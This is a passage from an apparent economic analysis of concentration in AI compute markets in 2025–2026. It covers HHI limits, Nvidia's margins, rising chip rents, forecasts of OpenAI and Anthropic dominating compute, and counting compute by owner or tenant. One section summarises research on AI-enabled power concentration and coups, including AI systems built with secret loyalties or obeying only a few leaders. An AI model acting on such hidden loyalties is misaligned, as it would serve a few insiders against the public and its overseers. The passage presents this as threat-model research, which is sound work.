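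The entry of new chips may matter more, because Nvidia's position is much stronger than any cloud's. Google and Amazon once designed chips mainly for themselves and now rent them to outsiders on a very large scale. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that a single Amazon campus in Indiana held Trainium2 chips equivalent to about 500,000 H100s at the end of 2025, much of Anthropic's compute at the time. In April 2026 Anthropic signed further deals with Amazon and Google, each for several gigawatts of capacity. A leading developer can therefore do a large part of its work without Nvidia.

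Smaller customers have alternatives to Nvidia too. GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices*, which tracks rental prices at more than 35 providers, lists four AMD models, from the MI300X to the MI355X. Start-ups such as Cerebras and Groq design chips mostly for inference and sell access to models running on them. Cerebras's customers have included Meta and the French AI developer Mistral.

The largest developers buy compute from several suppliers. OpenAI has used Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon. Anthropic added CoreWeave to its two main suppliers in 2026, then agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, a data centre of about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2. The price is up to $15 billion a year. Like Google, xAI now both competes with Anthropic and supplies it. A developer that can rent capacity even from a competitor hardly depends on one cloud.

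### How an efficient leader raises the index

Economists have a more general objection to the HHI that doesn't depend on this evidence about AI. Concentration can result from competition as well as weaken it. A company that finds a cheaper way to make something will usually take customers from its rivals, which raises the index and may lower the price.

The two clouds from the Cournot example show this. Suppose both start with costs of $40 per unit, and the price is again $100 minus the number of units they rent out. Then one cuts its costs to $10. The table compares the result with a merger that leaves costs unchanged.

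| Situation | HHI | Price | Units rented | Average markup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two clouds, both with costs of $40 | 5,000 | $60 | 40 | 33% |
| One cloud cuts its costs to $10 | 6,800 | $50 | 50 | 68% |
| The original two merge, costs stay at $40 | 10,000 | $70 | 30 | 43% |

Both changes raise the HHI, but customers gain from the cost cut and lose from the merger. The markup is highest after the cost cut, even though the price is lowest then, because the leader passes on only a third of its $30 saving. An analyst who saw only the HHI and the markups would therefore misjudge which market is worse for customers.

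Economists who study industries have long made this point. Akimitsu summarises several 2019 papers on it from the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* symposia on markups and antitrust. Steven Berry, Martin Gaynor and Fiona Scott Morton warned against returning to an older style of research that inferred market power directly from concentration, and called for studies of particular industries instead. Carl Shapiro argued that what matters is why concentration rose, which economists can judge only market by market. Chad Syverson stressed that conclusions depend on how economists define and measure market power, and that markups estimated from company accounts rest on strong assumptions.

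Nvidia is the obvious candidate for an efficient leader in AI compute. Its data-centre revenue reached $107.6 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026, up 110 percent from a year earlier. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8 percent before research and administrative costs. After those costs, operating income was still 67 percent of revenue.

Margins like these can come from having much better chips than rivals or from software that keeps customers from leaving, and Nvidia probably benefits from both. Its gross margin was 73.4 percent a year earlier, so the growth of Google's and Amazon's chips has not yet forced it to accept a lower one. The economists' objection is a reason not to infer harm from Nvidia's market share, but margins this high mean that competition is not keeping prices close to costs.

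### Where the market ends

Shapiro also warns, according to Akimitsu's summary, that a national or industry-wide figure may not correspond to any market in which customers choose. The choice of market can change the measured trend. Esteban Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues found that concentration in American product markets rose nationally from 1990 to 2014 but fell locally. Lanier Benkard and colleagues drew markets narrowly, around products that buyers treat as substitutes, and found that the median HHI fell between 1994 and 2019.

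National and local concentration can move in opposite directions when a large company enters many small markets. For example, ten regions of equal size might each have a single local cloud provider. If a national company then enters every region and wins half the customers in each, the national HHI rises from 1,000 to 2,750, because one firm now has 50 percent of the market and ten have 5 percent each. But every customer now has two suppliers to choose from instead of one, and the HHI in each region falls from 10,000 to 5,000.

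Whether AI compute resembles this example depends on the customer. A hospital that wants to run a small model can choose between a local provider, a neocloud, a hyperscaler and its own server, so a narrow market for hospitals might well be less concentrated than the industry. A market for developers that need huge clusters would be more concentrated. Copenhagen Economics accepts that conditions may differ between training and inference but says its data are too coarse to show how.

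Akimitsu replies that the boundary problem hardly affects the layers he measures, because each is a single step with few or no substitutes. This is convincing for ASML's lithography machines but less so for clouds, which customers can partly replace with their own servers, or for Nvidia's chips, which Anthropic has partly replaced with Google's and Amazon's. The critique is therefore strongest against the figures for the layers nearest the customer. Those are also the layers with an HHI below 1,800, and where the market boundary is drawn could understate their concentration as easily as overstate it.

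### Rising rents in 2026

Copenhagen Economics did its research between April and June 2025, when chip rents had been falling, but they have since risen. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that prices per GPU-hour (an hour's use of one chip) had risen by about 30 percent that year, most likely because of demand from OpenAI and Anthropic. Scott (2026), in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*, reported that Nebius, one of the neoclouds the Copenhagen Economics study presented as evidence of competition, would raise its hourly rates for four Nvidia models by 17 to 21 percent from 1 October.

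In November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that customers were renewing long leases on Hopper chips at up to twice the original price. Rents for the newer B300 had risen by more than 60 percent since its launch, according to an account of the call on the Chinese financial site 东方财富网, *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026). Nvidia gains when buyers believe that its chips hold their value, so Kress had a reason to choose striking examples. But the other reports also show prices rising, and a rise is remarkable for chips as old as Hopper, which have better successors.

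The size of the increase is harder to establish. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared two measures from the same week in October. An index of what neocloud customers actually paid for an H100 was $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate, from 36 listings by 34 providers, was 29 percent higher at $3.53. Comparing one year's transaction price with the next year's advertised price could therefore show a 29 percent increase when nothing had changed. Even the lower figure is above the $2 of 2024, though it is only about a third of the 2023 peak. Newer chips rent for far more, and their prices fluctuate. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B200 at $9.52 an hour and the B300 at $10.85 in late November, after a week in which their prices moved in opposite directions.

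Hourly rates also leave out the terms of the contract. Aran Khanna of Archera, a cloud cost management company, said in December that AI was forcing customers into multi-year commitments (Stevens, 2026, *Cloud cost management gets insurance backing in the AI era*). A customer who must sign for two years bears the risk that rental prices will fall and cannot switch to a cheaper entrant before the contract ends, so the deal could get worse even if the hourly price stayed the same.

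Rising rents do not prove that sellers have market power. Suppose a hundred equal clouds own 50 units of compute between them and cannot get more for a year. With the demand from the earlier example, they rent out everything at $50. If customers then become willing to pay $15 more per unit, the rent rises to $65, a 30 percent increase, even though the HHI is only 100 and no cloud has held anything back. Something like this seems to have happened in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so suppliers were expanding quickly, but demand grew faster.

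The same reasoning weakens the study's use of prices. If rents can rise without market power when demand exceeds supply, they can also fall without much competition when supply catches up. Copenhagen Economics treated falling prices as a sign of competition, and added in a footnote that prices had fallen even as usage grew, whereas a supply constraint would normally push them up. It also listed rising prices among the signs that would call for closer scrutiny, along with high concentration, limited choice and lasting barriers to entry. By that standard, the market needed closer scrutiny by mid-2026.

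More informative evidence would compare rents with the cost of adding capacity, or show whether suppliers leave usable chips idle. Investment figures help a little, because sellers who wanted to keep compute scarce would not invest so heavily in new capacity. The study cited a forecast that spending on data centres of all kinds would reach $1 trillion a year by 2029, and Epoch AI expected AI investment alone to approach that rate in 2026. However, each seller may also be building to secure a dominant position later.

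Prices for end users have meanwhile fallen. Kress said that the price of tokens, the units of text by which developers charge for their models, had dropped nearly 60 percent since May. She argued that this had increased demand for chips, and cited OpenRouter, where weekly usage was 35 times what it had been a year before. So the growth of inference, which Copenhagen Economics expected to make compute easier to obtain, has so far helped make it scarcer. A start-up that rents chips could reasonably describe 2026 as a year of rising prices, even though prices have fallen for companies that buy answers from a model.

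### Dependence on Nvidia and on large customers

Most neoclouds depend on Nvidia for their chips, so the more than 100 providers in the count are not all independent rivals. Competition among clouds can reduce what they add to the price, but not what Nvidia charges them. In the earlier example of successive monopolies, customers paid $80. If a hundred clouds competed so hard that they earned nothing on top of the chip price, customers would pay $60, and sales would double from 20 to 40 units. Only a rival chip could push the price lower, because the chipmaker would still charge $60 no matter how many clouds competed.

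Nvidia also influences which clouds can grow. An analyst asked in November whether the shortage would change how the company divided its chips among hyperscalers, AI developers and neoclouds. Kress answered that Nvidia charges customers the same price, and that before shipping it checks whether the data centre can receive the equipment and whether the project has its funding. For some customers rated below investment grade, it also checks whether anyone has committed to rent the compute. These precautions are sensible for a seller with too few chips, but they favour companies that have money, electricity and a large tenant before they start.

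Nvidia is also an investor in CoreWeave, which is both its customer and its supplier. It has agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion for a planned campus in Ohio, where OpenAI is to lease nine buildings for 20 years. Nvidia's commitments to suppliers and customers total $540 billion, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). Of this, $390 billion is for purchases from suppliers. That amount rose by $111 billion in one quarter, mainly because of multiyear orders for memory, which Nvidia's rivals also need.

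Many entrants similarly rely on a large customer. Compute Forecast's *Boost Run Lands $525.6 Million Cohere AI Cloud Deal* (2026) describes a five-year contract between a small neocloud and the developer Cohere, worth about $105 million a year. A contract like this can persuade lenders to finance a company that could not otherwise have entered the market, but it also makes the company dependent on that customer. If a few large developers cut their spending, the neoclouds that built for them could fail together, and the hyperscalers would be well placed to buy their remaining assets. Wheeler's *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) warns of this outcome and compares it to what happened to the American railroads.

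Even so, these entrants give the largest developers bargaining power. OpenAI can ask five suppliers for a price, and each of them knows about the other four. Smaller customers benefit less from the new suppliers, because a chip promised to Cohere for five years is not available to anyone else. Anthropic gained a supplier when xAI rented it all of Colossus 1, but the deal left no chips there for a start-up looking for a hundred.

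## The view that what matters is who can direct compute at frontier AI

The Colossus 1 deal gave a large developer more compute. Some people think this is what matters about the deal, because they worry less about prices than about who could use AI to gain power over everyone else. They would worry just as much if a hundred cloud providers sold compute cheaply but one or two developers used most of it.

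### Extreme concentration of power

Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, define power as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it favours even when others resist, an idea they adapt from the sociologist Max Weber. They call a concentration of power extreme when it meets three conditions. First, AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire a great deal of power, whether economic, political or military power or power over what people believe. Second, that actor or group uses the power to severely disempower a majority of people. Third, the new order becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

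Compute matters mainly for how an actor acquires power. Stead and Hobbs list uneven access to hardware as one route, alongside uneven access to the best models and the advantage of combining AI with something else, such as a government's security forces. For hardware, they point to the large shares held by Nvidia, TSMC and the three biggest cloud providers. Those shares show who could withhold compute, but they are weaker evidence about who could use it to overpower others, because TSMC doesn't run the chips it makes and the cloud providers rent out much of their capacity.

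This danger differs from ordinary monopoly because the resulting power could become entrenched. A company that overcharges tends to attract competitors, and rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers who could refuse to cooperate. Stead and Hobbs argue that a leader with loyal AI systems would need far fewer such people. A self-reinforcing capability lead could also leave rival companies and countries permanently behind.

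*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI could enable a coup. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them. The heads of an AI project could build systems with secret loyalties. A few insiders could also gain exclusive access to systems that far exceed humans at weapons design, strategy, persuasion or hacking. Of the three, exclusive access depends most directly on compute, because insiders with more compute can run more copies of a system.

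In all of these cases, the group that seizes power may be much smaller than a company, but a concentration index normally treats each company as a single holder. Suppose three executives can direct a fifth of the world's compute without anyone else knowing what they run on it. Their company adds 400 points to the HHI. Another company with twice the share would add 1,600 points, yet it might be less dangerous because outside inspectors check what its strongest systems do. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that AI projects share access to frontier systems with several parties, and that governments buy AI for critical uses from several independent suppliers. Sharing access to frontier systems would not change the HHI for compute.

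### Absolute capacity and the leader ratio

On this view, the leader's compute and its lead over the runner-up matter more than the overall index. The leader ratio is the leader's compute divided by the runner-up's.

Absolute capacity matters because some projects need a minimum amount. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, estimates in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028* that the first stage of training for Anthropic's Mythos model took a little under 200 megawatts for about two months. A developer with 20 megawatts could not have finished that stage in the same time, whatever its share of the world total. A developer's capacity can also grow quickly while its share stays the same. If the world total triples every year, a developer that keeps a 2 percent share has nine times as much compute after two years.

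The leader ratio matters because rivals are one of the main checks on a leader. A rival whose systems are nearly as strong as the leader's can defend itself, offer others an alternative, and notice when the leader does something alarming. The HHI does not capture this, as these two invented markets show.

| Shares (percent) | HHI | Leader ratio | Runner-up's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 40, 10, 10 | 3,400 | 1.0 | none |
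| 50, 20, 20, 10 | 3,400 | 2.5 | 10 months |

The lag is the time the runner-up needs to reach the leader's present amount of compute. If the leader has r times as much compute as the runner-up, and the runner-up's compute grows g-fold each year, the lag in years is ln r / ln g. The table assumes that compute triples each year, so a ratio of 2.5 gives a lag of 0.83 years, or about ten months. If the leader's compute grows at the same rate, the lag stays the same.

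A high ratio is not always more dangerous. The leader with 50 percent faces three rivals that could match its compute by combining. In the other market, the two equal leaders could agree to act together and control 80 percent. Which market is more dangerous depends on who is likely to cooperate with whom, which cannot be determined from shares alone.

Among actual developers, the ratio of the leader's compute to the runner-up's was probably close to 1 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts OpenAI perhaps narrowly ahead of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, but the estimate for DeepMind is uncertain enough that DeepMind may have led.

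### The AI Power Disparity Index

If compute is only one source of power, an index of power could include the others too. The AI Power Disparity Index, proposed in 2025, is an attempt to build one. It starts from pairs of actors, on the grounds that power is always power over someone. Its first list of actors covers the technology sector, governments, academia and civil society.

The index's account of what one actor can do to another follows the political scientist Robert Dahl. An actor's bases are its resources, such as compute, data, money and expertise. Its means are the ways it can use them, such as passing a law or cutting off a service. The scope is what the other actor might do differently as a result, and the degree is how much more or less likely each of those actions becomes. The index also includes what the powerful actor gives up to exert influence and what the other gives up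 by complying. Compute is therefore only one of the bases, and it gives its holder little power without a means of using it.

So far the index is a framework without scores. It represents each relationship as a list of six entries and does not specify a formula for combining them into one number. Experts would choose the indicators, the data and the level of detail through the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers, and revise their own until the answers stabilize.

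The proposed index leaves a lot to judgement. Suppose experts rate a developer 8 out of 10 for bases and 3 for means, and a government 4 and 9. With equal weights, the government scores higher, by 6.5 to 5.5. If bases get 70 percent of the weight, the scores are reversed. The HHI also involves choices, but analysts who agree on the shares all get the same number. The proposed index describes power more fully, but its result depends on the panel of experts. It would also need to split the technology sector into separate companies to show whether one developer was gaining a lead over the others.

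### Patel's forecast

Patel expects OpenAI and Anthropic to control most of the world's usable compute by the end of 2028, much of it rented from other companies. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he estimated that the two developers would take about a third of the compute coming online in 2026. He expects their share of new compute to rise to 40 to 50 percent in 2027.

His reason is that they earn more from each unit of compute. By his figures, a megawatt of AI compute typically rents for $10 million to $15 million a year, and Anthropic's revenue has been as high as $50 million per megawatt. A company with that revenue can pay $25 million for a megawatt and still have money left over, while an owner that earns $20 million per megawatt from its own models makes more money by renting the chips out. SpaceX, xAI's parent company, did so at $25 million to $40 million per megawatt. The two developers also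 have far more to spend than a year ago. Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, found that their combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026.

Compute can become concentrated among a few tenants without a monopoly anywhere in its supply. This happens most readily when many owners compete and each is free to rent to the highest bidder, because the chips then go to whoever earns the most from them. A market with a low HHI for owners could therefore produce a high HHI for tenants, so evidence that supply is competitive doesn't rule out concentrated power over how compute is used.

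Dylan Patel doubts that the two can buy so much compute at today's prices. Anyone can rent a rack of chips, run a freely available model such as China's Kimi, and earn more than the rack costs, so other users will not give up their compute cheaply. His host, Dwarkesh Patel (no relation), suggested that the two might together have 100 gigawatts by the end of 2028. Dylan Patel called that a very aggressive goal. They would have to take 70 to 80 percent of all new compute that year, which he thinks would push rents to between $25 million and $50 million per megawatt. Yet he expects most compute to rent for less than $20 million per megawatt at the end of 2027, since most builders must sign up a customer before they can borrow. Rents would therefore have to rise sharply within a year for the two to reach 100 gigawatts.

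The publicly known plans are smaller than Patel's forecast. *Anthropic's Mega Data Center Sprint ahead of its Mega-AI IPO* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter that draws on reporting by The Information, shows Anthropic's capacity rising from 5 gigawatts in 2026 to 9.5 in 2027 and more than 15 in 2028. OpenAI has forecast internally that it will reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, according to Epoch AI. If that means 12, up from 5 or 6 at the end of 2026, the two companies would together add about 11 gigawatts in 2027. Patel expects the world to add 50 that year, so their share would be a little over a fifth, half the share he predicts for them.

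Some of the gap arises because Patel counts the chips that Amazon uses to serve Anthropic's models to its own customers. Epoch AI estimates that such chips would add about a quarter to each developer's total, which is too little to close the gap. The developers may have signed further contracts since those plans were made, and Patel says his figure for 2027 reflects deals already signed. Still, the public numbers suggest that his date is early.

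It also matters how the developers use their compute. Patel estimates that a leading developer uses about 40 percent of its compute to serve customers and the rest for research and training. Customers decide what the compute serving them does, and he thinks they have so far received most of the value the models create. But he expects developers to shift compute towards their own research, because a better model is worth more to them than another year's sales. If he is right, the two developers could gain power faster than their share of revenue suggests.

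### Epoch AI's illustration

Epoch AI shows how quickly a modest difference in growth rates can have this effect. Suppose two developers together use 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple it every year, as OpenAI did through 2025, while the world total triples. Their share after t years is

20% × (4/3)ᵗ

The share doubles when (4/3)ᵗ reaches 2, which takes ln 2 / ln(4/3), or about 2.4 years. The two pass 40 percent after that time and 80 percent after about 4.8 years. In the table, the world total starts at 100 units.

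| Year | Two developers | Everyone else | Joint share | Part of that year's new compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 80 | 20% | – |
| 1 | 80 | 220 | 27% | 30% |
| 2 | 320 | 580 | 36% | 40% |
| 3 | 1,280 | 1,420 | 47% | 53% |
| 4 | 5,120 | 2,980 | 63% | 71% |
| 5 | 20,480 | 3,820 | 84% | 95% |

Epoch AI calls the illustration naive, but its first two years are close to what Patel describes. Epoch AI thinks the two had 15 to 20 percent of compute at the end of 2025. If that is year 0, they take 30 percent of new compute in 2026 and 40 percent in 2027, and still have just under half of the total at the end of 2028. If they instead took 45 percent of new compute in 2027, they would need about 56 percent of what the world adds in 2028 to have a majority by the end of that year. That is well below the 70 to 80 percent needed for 100 gigawatts, so Patel's forecast of a majority could come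 true even if the two fall short of 100 gigawatts.

The HHI would be slow to reflect the change. If the two developers are equal in size, they contribute 200 points at the start, 800 when their joint share is 40 percent and 3,200 when it is 80 percent. Their contribution alone would not reach the American threshold of 1,800 until they had 60 percent of the world's compute, nearly four years in. The leader ratio would be 1 throughout.

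Everyone else's compute keeps growing for five years, but by a smaller factor each year, from 2.75 in the first to 1.28 in the fifth. In the sixth year the two developers would need more compute than exists, so the growth rates cannot continue that long.

Small changes in the growth rates move the dates by years. In November 2026, Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. If that rate continued and the two developers' compute grew fourfold a year, they would reach 40 percent in 1.6 years and 80 percent in 3.2. If their compute grew threefold a year, they would need 4.8 and 9.7 years. Both cases are realistic, since Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the growth of OpenAI's spending at threefold. Spending is an imperfect guide to compute, however, because better chips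 make compute grow faster than spending and higher rents make it grow more slowly.

### What could stop the two developers

A shortage of chips would slow the developers' growth but not necessarily the rise in their share. If factories can add only a limited amount of compute and the two developers outbid everyone else for it, the others get less. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put growth in the supply of tokens at three- to fourfold a year and in demand at about tenfold, so the present shortage may well last. Patel does not expect factories to catch up quickly, because ASML's machines need mirrors from the German company Carl Zeiss, and he thinks current plans allow for about 100 machines in 2030.

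Once the two use nearly all the world's AI compute, their compute can grow only as fast as the total supply. Epoch AI calculates that sustaining fourfold growth from that point would require investment in AI data centres and chips to more than double each year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It considers that feasible only if AI has begun to speed up the whole economy.

Capital has not been the obstacle so far. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind a programme that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Investors committed $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs and another $15.2 billion for five data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. The chip company Broadcom, which gains from TPU sales, agreed to cover most of the lenders' losses on $30 billion of the TPU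 debt if Anthropic stops paying. Most of that $30 billion carries 5.75 percent interest, while the remaining $4.5 billion, which is unprotected and ranks behind the rest for repayment, carries 8.5 percent.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit, and the evidence supports that conclusion for the next year or two. But 100 gigawatts is about 70 times the capacity of those five data centres. Google guarantees part of the data-centre rent, and neither it nor Broadcom could take on 70 times the risk as easily.

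Politics may be a tighter constraint than money. Patel points to local restrictions on new data centres and to pressure on developers to hold back their strongest models. A developer that cannot sell its best model earns less per megawatt, so it is less able to outbid others for compute. His host worried that if a government delays a model's release by six months but allows internal use, the developer could spend those months building its successor while everyone else works with older systems. Such a rule might reduce the developer's share of compute but increase its lead in capability.

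Rivals could also grow faster than the forecast allows. Patel thinks China now receives less than 10 percent of new AI compute but could add 50 gigawatts in 2029, equivalent to about 20 gigawatts of American chips if most of the chips China adds are Chinese-made. Nvidia also has reasons to prevent a market with two customers. In Sequoia Capital's *Why Hardware-Software Co-Design Is AI’s Real 100x*, Patel describes Nvidia's founder, Jensen Huang, as funding neoclouds to create a "multipolar world". More neoclouds would mean more owners, but they could all rent their compute to OpenAI and Anthropic.

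Companies that both own chips and build models are a stronger counterweight. Patel thinks only Meta and SpaceX could plausibly take third place, because they can afford to build data centres without first finding a tenant. Each can decide whether to train its own models on the chips or rent the chips out at a high price. Meta would have little reason to rent to a competitor if its own models earned as much per megawatt as Anthropic's. SpaceX has so far found renting to competitors more profitable.

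## Whose compute is counted: owner, tenant, investor or state

A concentration index can group chips by owner, by user, by who profits from them or by country. For example, Anthropic rented Colossus 1, near Memphis, Tennessee, from SpaceX in May 2026. The chips did not move, and they still count as SpaceX's in a table of owners, but they now count as Anthropic's in a table of users.

| Basis of the count | Who gets Colossus 1 | What the count helps to answer |
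|---|---|---|
| Owner | SpaceX | Who can choose the tenants and set the rent |
| Tenant | Anthropic | Who can decide what the chips run |
| Investor | Shareholders of both companies | Who profits, and how hard rivals have reason to compete |
| State | United States | Which government can regulate the chips or cut off access |

People who call AI compute a concentrated market mostly count owners and sellers, while those who worry about power over frontier AI want to count tenants. Some of their disagreement comes from this difference in who is counted.

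### Owners

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers, including Oracle, owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone owned roughly a quarter of the total, the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google's own TPUs accounted for almost 4 million of that.

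Some texts give the five companies a smaller share. Epoch AI's newsletter put it at about two-thirds, and the trade-press article *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (Network World, 2026) put it at more than 60 percent. A mistake in the data probably explains the difference. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), Epoch AI did not subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the dataset's "Other" category until 15 April 2026, which made the world total about 1 million H100e too high. Lowering the total from 21 million to 20 million H100e raises the five companies' share (14.2 million H100e) from 68 to 71 percent.

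The next table gives an HHI calculated from the ownership estimates and a world total of 20 million H100e. The figures for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle are Network World's rounded versions of Epoch AI's data, with Microsoft's "just under 3.5 million" entered as 3.4 million. The figures for CoreWeave and xAI (now part of SpaceX) come from Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

| Owner, end of 2025 | H100e (millions) | Share (percent) | Contribution to HHI |
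|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 25.0 | 625 |
| Microsoft | 3.4 | 17.0 | 289 |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 12.5 | 156 |
| Meta | 2.3 | 11.5 | 132 |
| Oracle | 1.0 | 5.0 | 25 |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 4.3 | 18 |
| xAI | 0.55 | 2.8 | 8 |

The contributions add up to 1,253, about the same as for eight equal owners. Chinese companies, dozens of neoclouds and firms such as Tesla own the remaining 22 percent. If none of them is larger than CoreWeave, they can add at most 94 points. The index for owners is therefore well below the American threshold of 1,800. It is close to the 1,346 for cloud revenue in 2026, although Amazon earns the most from cloud services and Google owns the most AI chips.

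Epoch AI uses "owner" to mean the company that controls the chips, which it tries to identify without applying a strict legal test. It credits all of Colossus 2 to xAI, although outside investors own part of it. At the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, it credits the computing equipment to Oracle, which reportedly buys all of it. The developer Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl own or co-own the site, and OpenAI uses the equipment.

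Anthropic's orders for TPUs could soon make the definition matter more. Broadcom, which makes the chips with Google, reported $21 billion of orders from Anthropic, and Epoch AI estimates that the gigawatt planned for 2026 would take roughly 600,000 TPUv7 chips. That is about 1.4 million H100e, more than all the compute Anthropic used at the end of 2025. If Anthropic buys the chips outright, it becomes one of the world's larger owners, but if investors buy them and lease them to Anthropic, it remains a tenant with almost the same control over what they run. The orders seem to go with a data-centre project whose ownership Epoch AI describes as complicated.

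Counting compute by owner is most useful to someone looking for a supplier, but the count includes chips that their owners don't rent out. Meta had no cloud business in 2025, so its 11.5 percent share gave other companies no additional supplier. CoreWeave rented out its chips, but one customer, almost certainly Microsoft, supplied 72 percent of its revenue in 2025. A start-up that saw CoreWeave's 850,000 H100e in a table could easily overestimate how much was available to rent.

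### Tenants and in-house developers

In September 2026 Epoch AI published estimates of how much compute five frontier developers were using at the end of 2025. The estimates cover compute used for research, training and inference, whether the developer rented the chips or its parent company owned them. Epoch AI gives each estimate as an interval that it judges has a 90 percent chance of containing the true figure.

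| Developer, December 2025 | Median (H100e) | 90% interval (millions) | Share of the five (percent) | Contribution to HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1.25–2.19 | 28.4 | 809 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1.01–2.55 | 25.8 | 668 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 0.84–1.72 | 19.4 | 377 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 0.61–1.64 | 16.3 | 264 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 0.55–0.70 | 10.0 | 101 |

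The HHI among these five developers is 2,219, equivalent to about 4.5 developers of equal size. This is above 1,800, but any group of five scores at least 2,000, so most of the index reflects the number of developers counted. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives a slightly higher figure for SpaceXAI, 635,000, which would lower the index by 8 points.

Ownership is slightly more concentrated than use when the five largest owners are compared only with one another, as the five developers are. The owners' HHI is then 2,435, against 2,219 for the developers. The owners' HHI of 1,253 isn't directly comparable with the developers' 2,219, because it is based on shares of the world's compute, while the developers' HHI is based on shares of what the five of them use.

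The list of users is also incomplete. Epoch AI (2026) covers only the largest American developers, which it believes had the most compute, and has yet to add the leading Chinese ones. Microsoft and Amazon, the second- and third-largest owners, also train large models, but no one outside the companies seems to know how much compute they use for this.

The HHI among the five developers barely changed during 2025. It was 2,195 at the end of 2024, based on Epoch AI's median estimates of 420,000 H100e for DeepMind, 386,000 for OpenAI, 248,000 for Meta, 209,000 for Anthropic and 203,000 for xAI. Over the next year, their combined compute grew about fourfold, from 1.5 million to 6.1 million H100e, while the world's stock roughly tripled. Their share of the world's compute therefore rose, but the HHI is calculated from each developer's share of the five's combined total, and those shares hardly changed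 because the five grew at similar rates. Anyone worried about developers as a group also needs to know their joint share of the world's compute.

OpenAI ranks first in the table of users but doesn't appear in the table of owners because, like Anthropic, it rents virtually everything it uses. Google, by contrast, owns far more than its laboratory DeepMind uses. Epoch AI estimates that about 3.4 million of Google's 5 million H100e were running at the end of 2025, and that DeepMind used a little under half of those. Meta's laboratory likewise used roughly half of its parent's running chips, and Meta used the rest mainly to choose the posts and advertisements people see.

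Crediting DeepMind and Meta's laboratory with all the compute their parent companies own would be a large error. DeepMind would appear to have almost three times as much as OpenAI, when the two were probably close, and the HHI among the five would be about 2,980.

A parent company's fleet still affects what its laboratory could do later. Google can give DeepMind chips it now uses for advertising, or keep capacity when a tenant's contract ends, whereas OpenAI has to find someone willing to rent to it. The table of users is the better guide to who can train a large model this year, while the table of owners better shows who could expand quickly if renting became difficult.

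### Colossus 1 in both counts

By the end of 2025, Colossus 1 had 200,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips and 30,000 of its newer Blackwell chips, or about 280,000 H100e. xAI owned and used them, so both tables credited them to the same company.

If the rental of Colossus 1 had been the only change since December 2025, Anthropic would have 1.47 million H100e and SpaceXAI 335,000. The contract would shift control over compute without any merger or sale of chips, so the HHI for owners would stay at 1,253, while the HHI among the five developers would rise by 128 points to 2,347. That increase exceeds the 100-point threshold in the American merger guidelines, although the guidelines don't cover rental contracts and the five developers are not a market in the legal sense.

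SpaceXAI's compute did not shrink, because SpaceX was building so fast. Colossus 1 and 2 together reached about 1.4 million H100e by mid-2026, which left up to 1.1 million for SpaceXAI. Epoch AI reports that Google, the other large tenant, agreed to rent 110,000 chips from SpaceX for $920 million a month, starting in October 2026. Google is the world's largest owner of AI compute, with far more than SpaceX, and also rents compute to Anthropic.

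Chains like this make double counting easy. If an analyst adds the chips each company owns to those it rents, the chips Google rents from SpaceX count once for SpaceX and again for Google. If Google rented them to one of its own cloud customers, they could count a third time. Epoch AI avoids this in its estimates for developers by leaving out chips that a parent company rents to others. DeepMind's total, for example, excludes the Google chips that Anthropic uses.

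A tenant controls chips only until the contract ends, so crediting them to the tenant makes more sense when the contract is long. SemiAnalysis describes five-year cloud contracts as typical. Five years is a long time in an industry growing this fast, so the tenant may well matter more than the owner for most of a chip's useful life.

### Models in someone else's cloud

When a cloud company runs another company's model, it is hard to say whose compute that is. A business can buy access to Anthropic's Claude from Anthropic, or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which run the model in their own clouds. Microsoft has long offered OpenAI's models in the same way. The cloud company decides how many chips to set aside for the model, and the customers decide what to ask it. The developer made the model but may be unable to move those chips to its own research.

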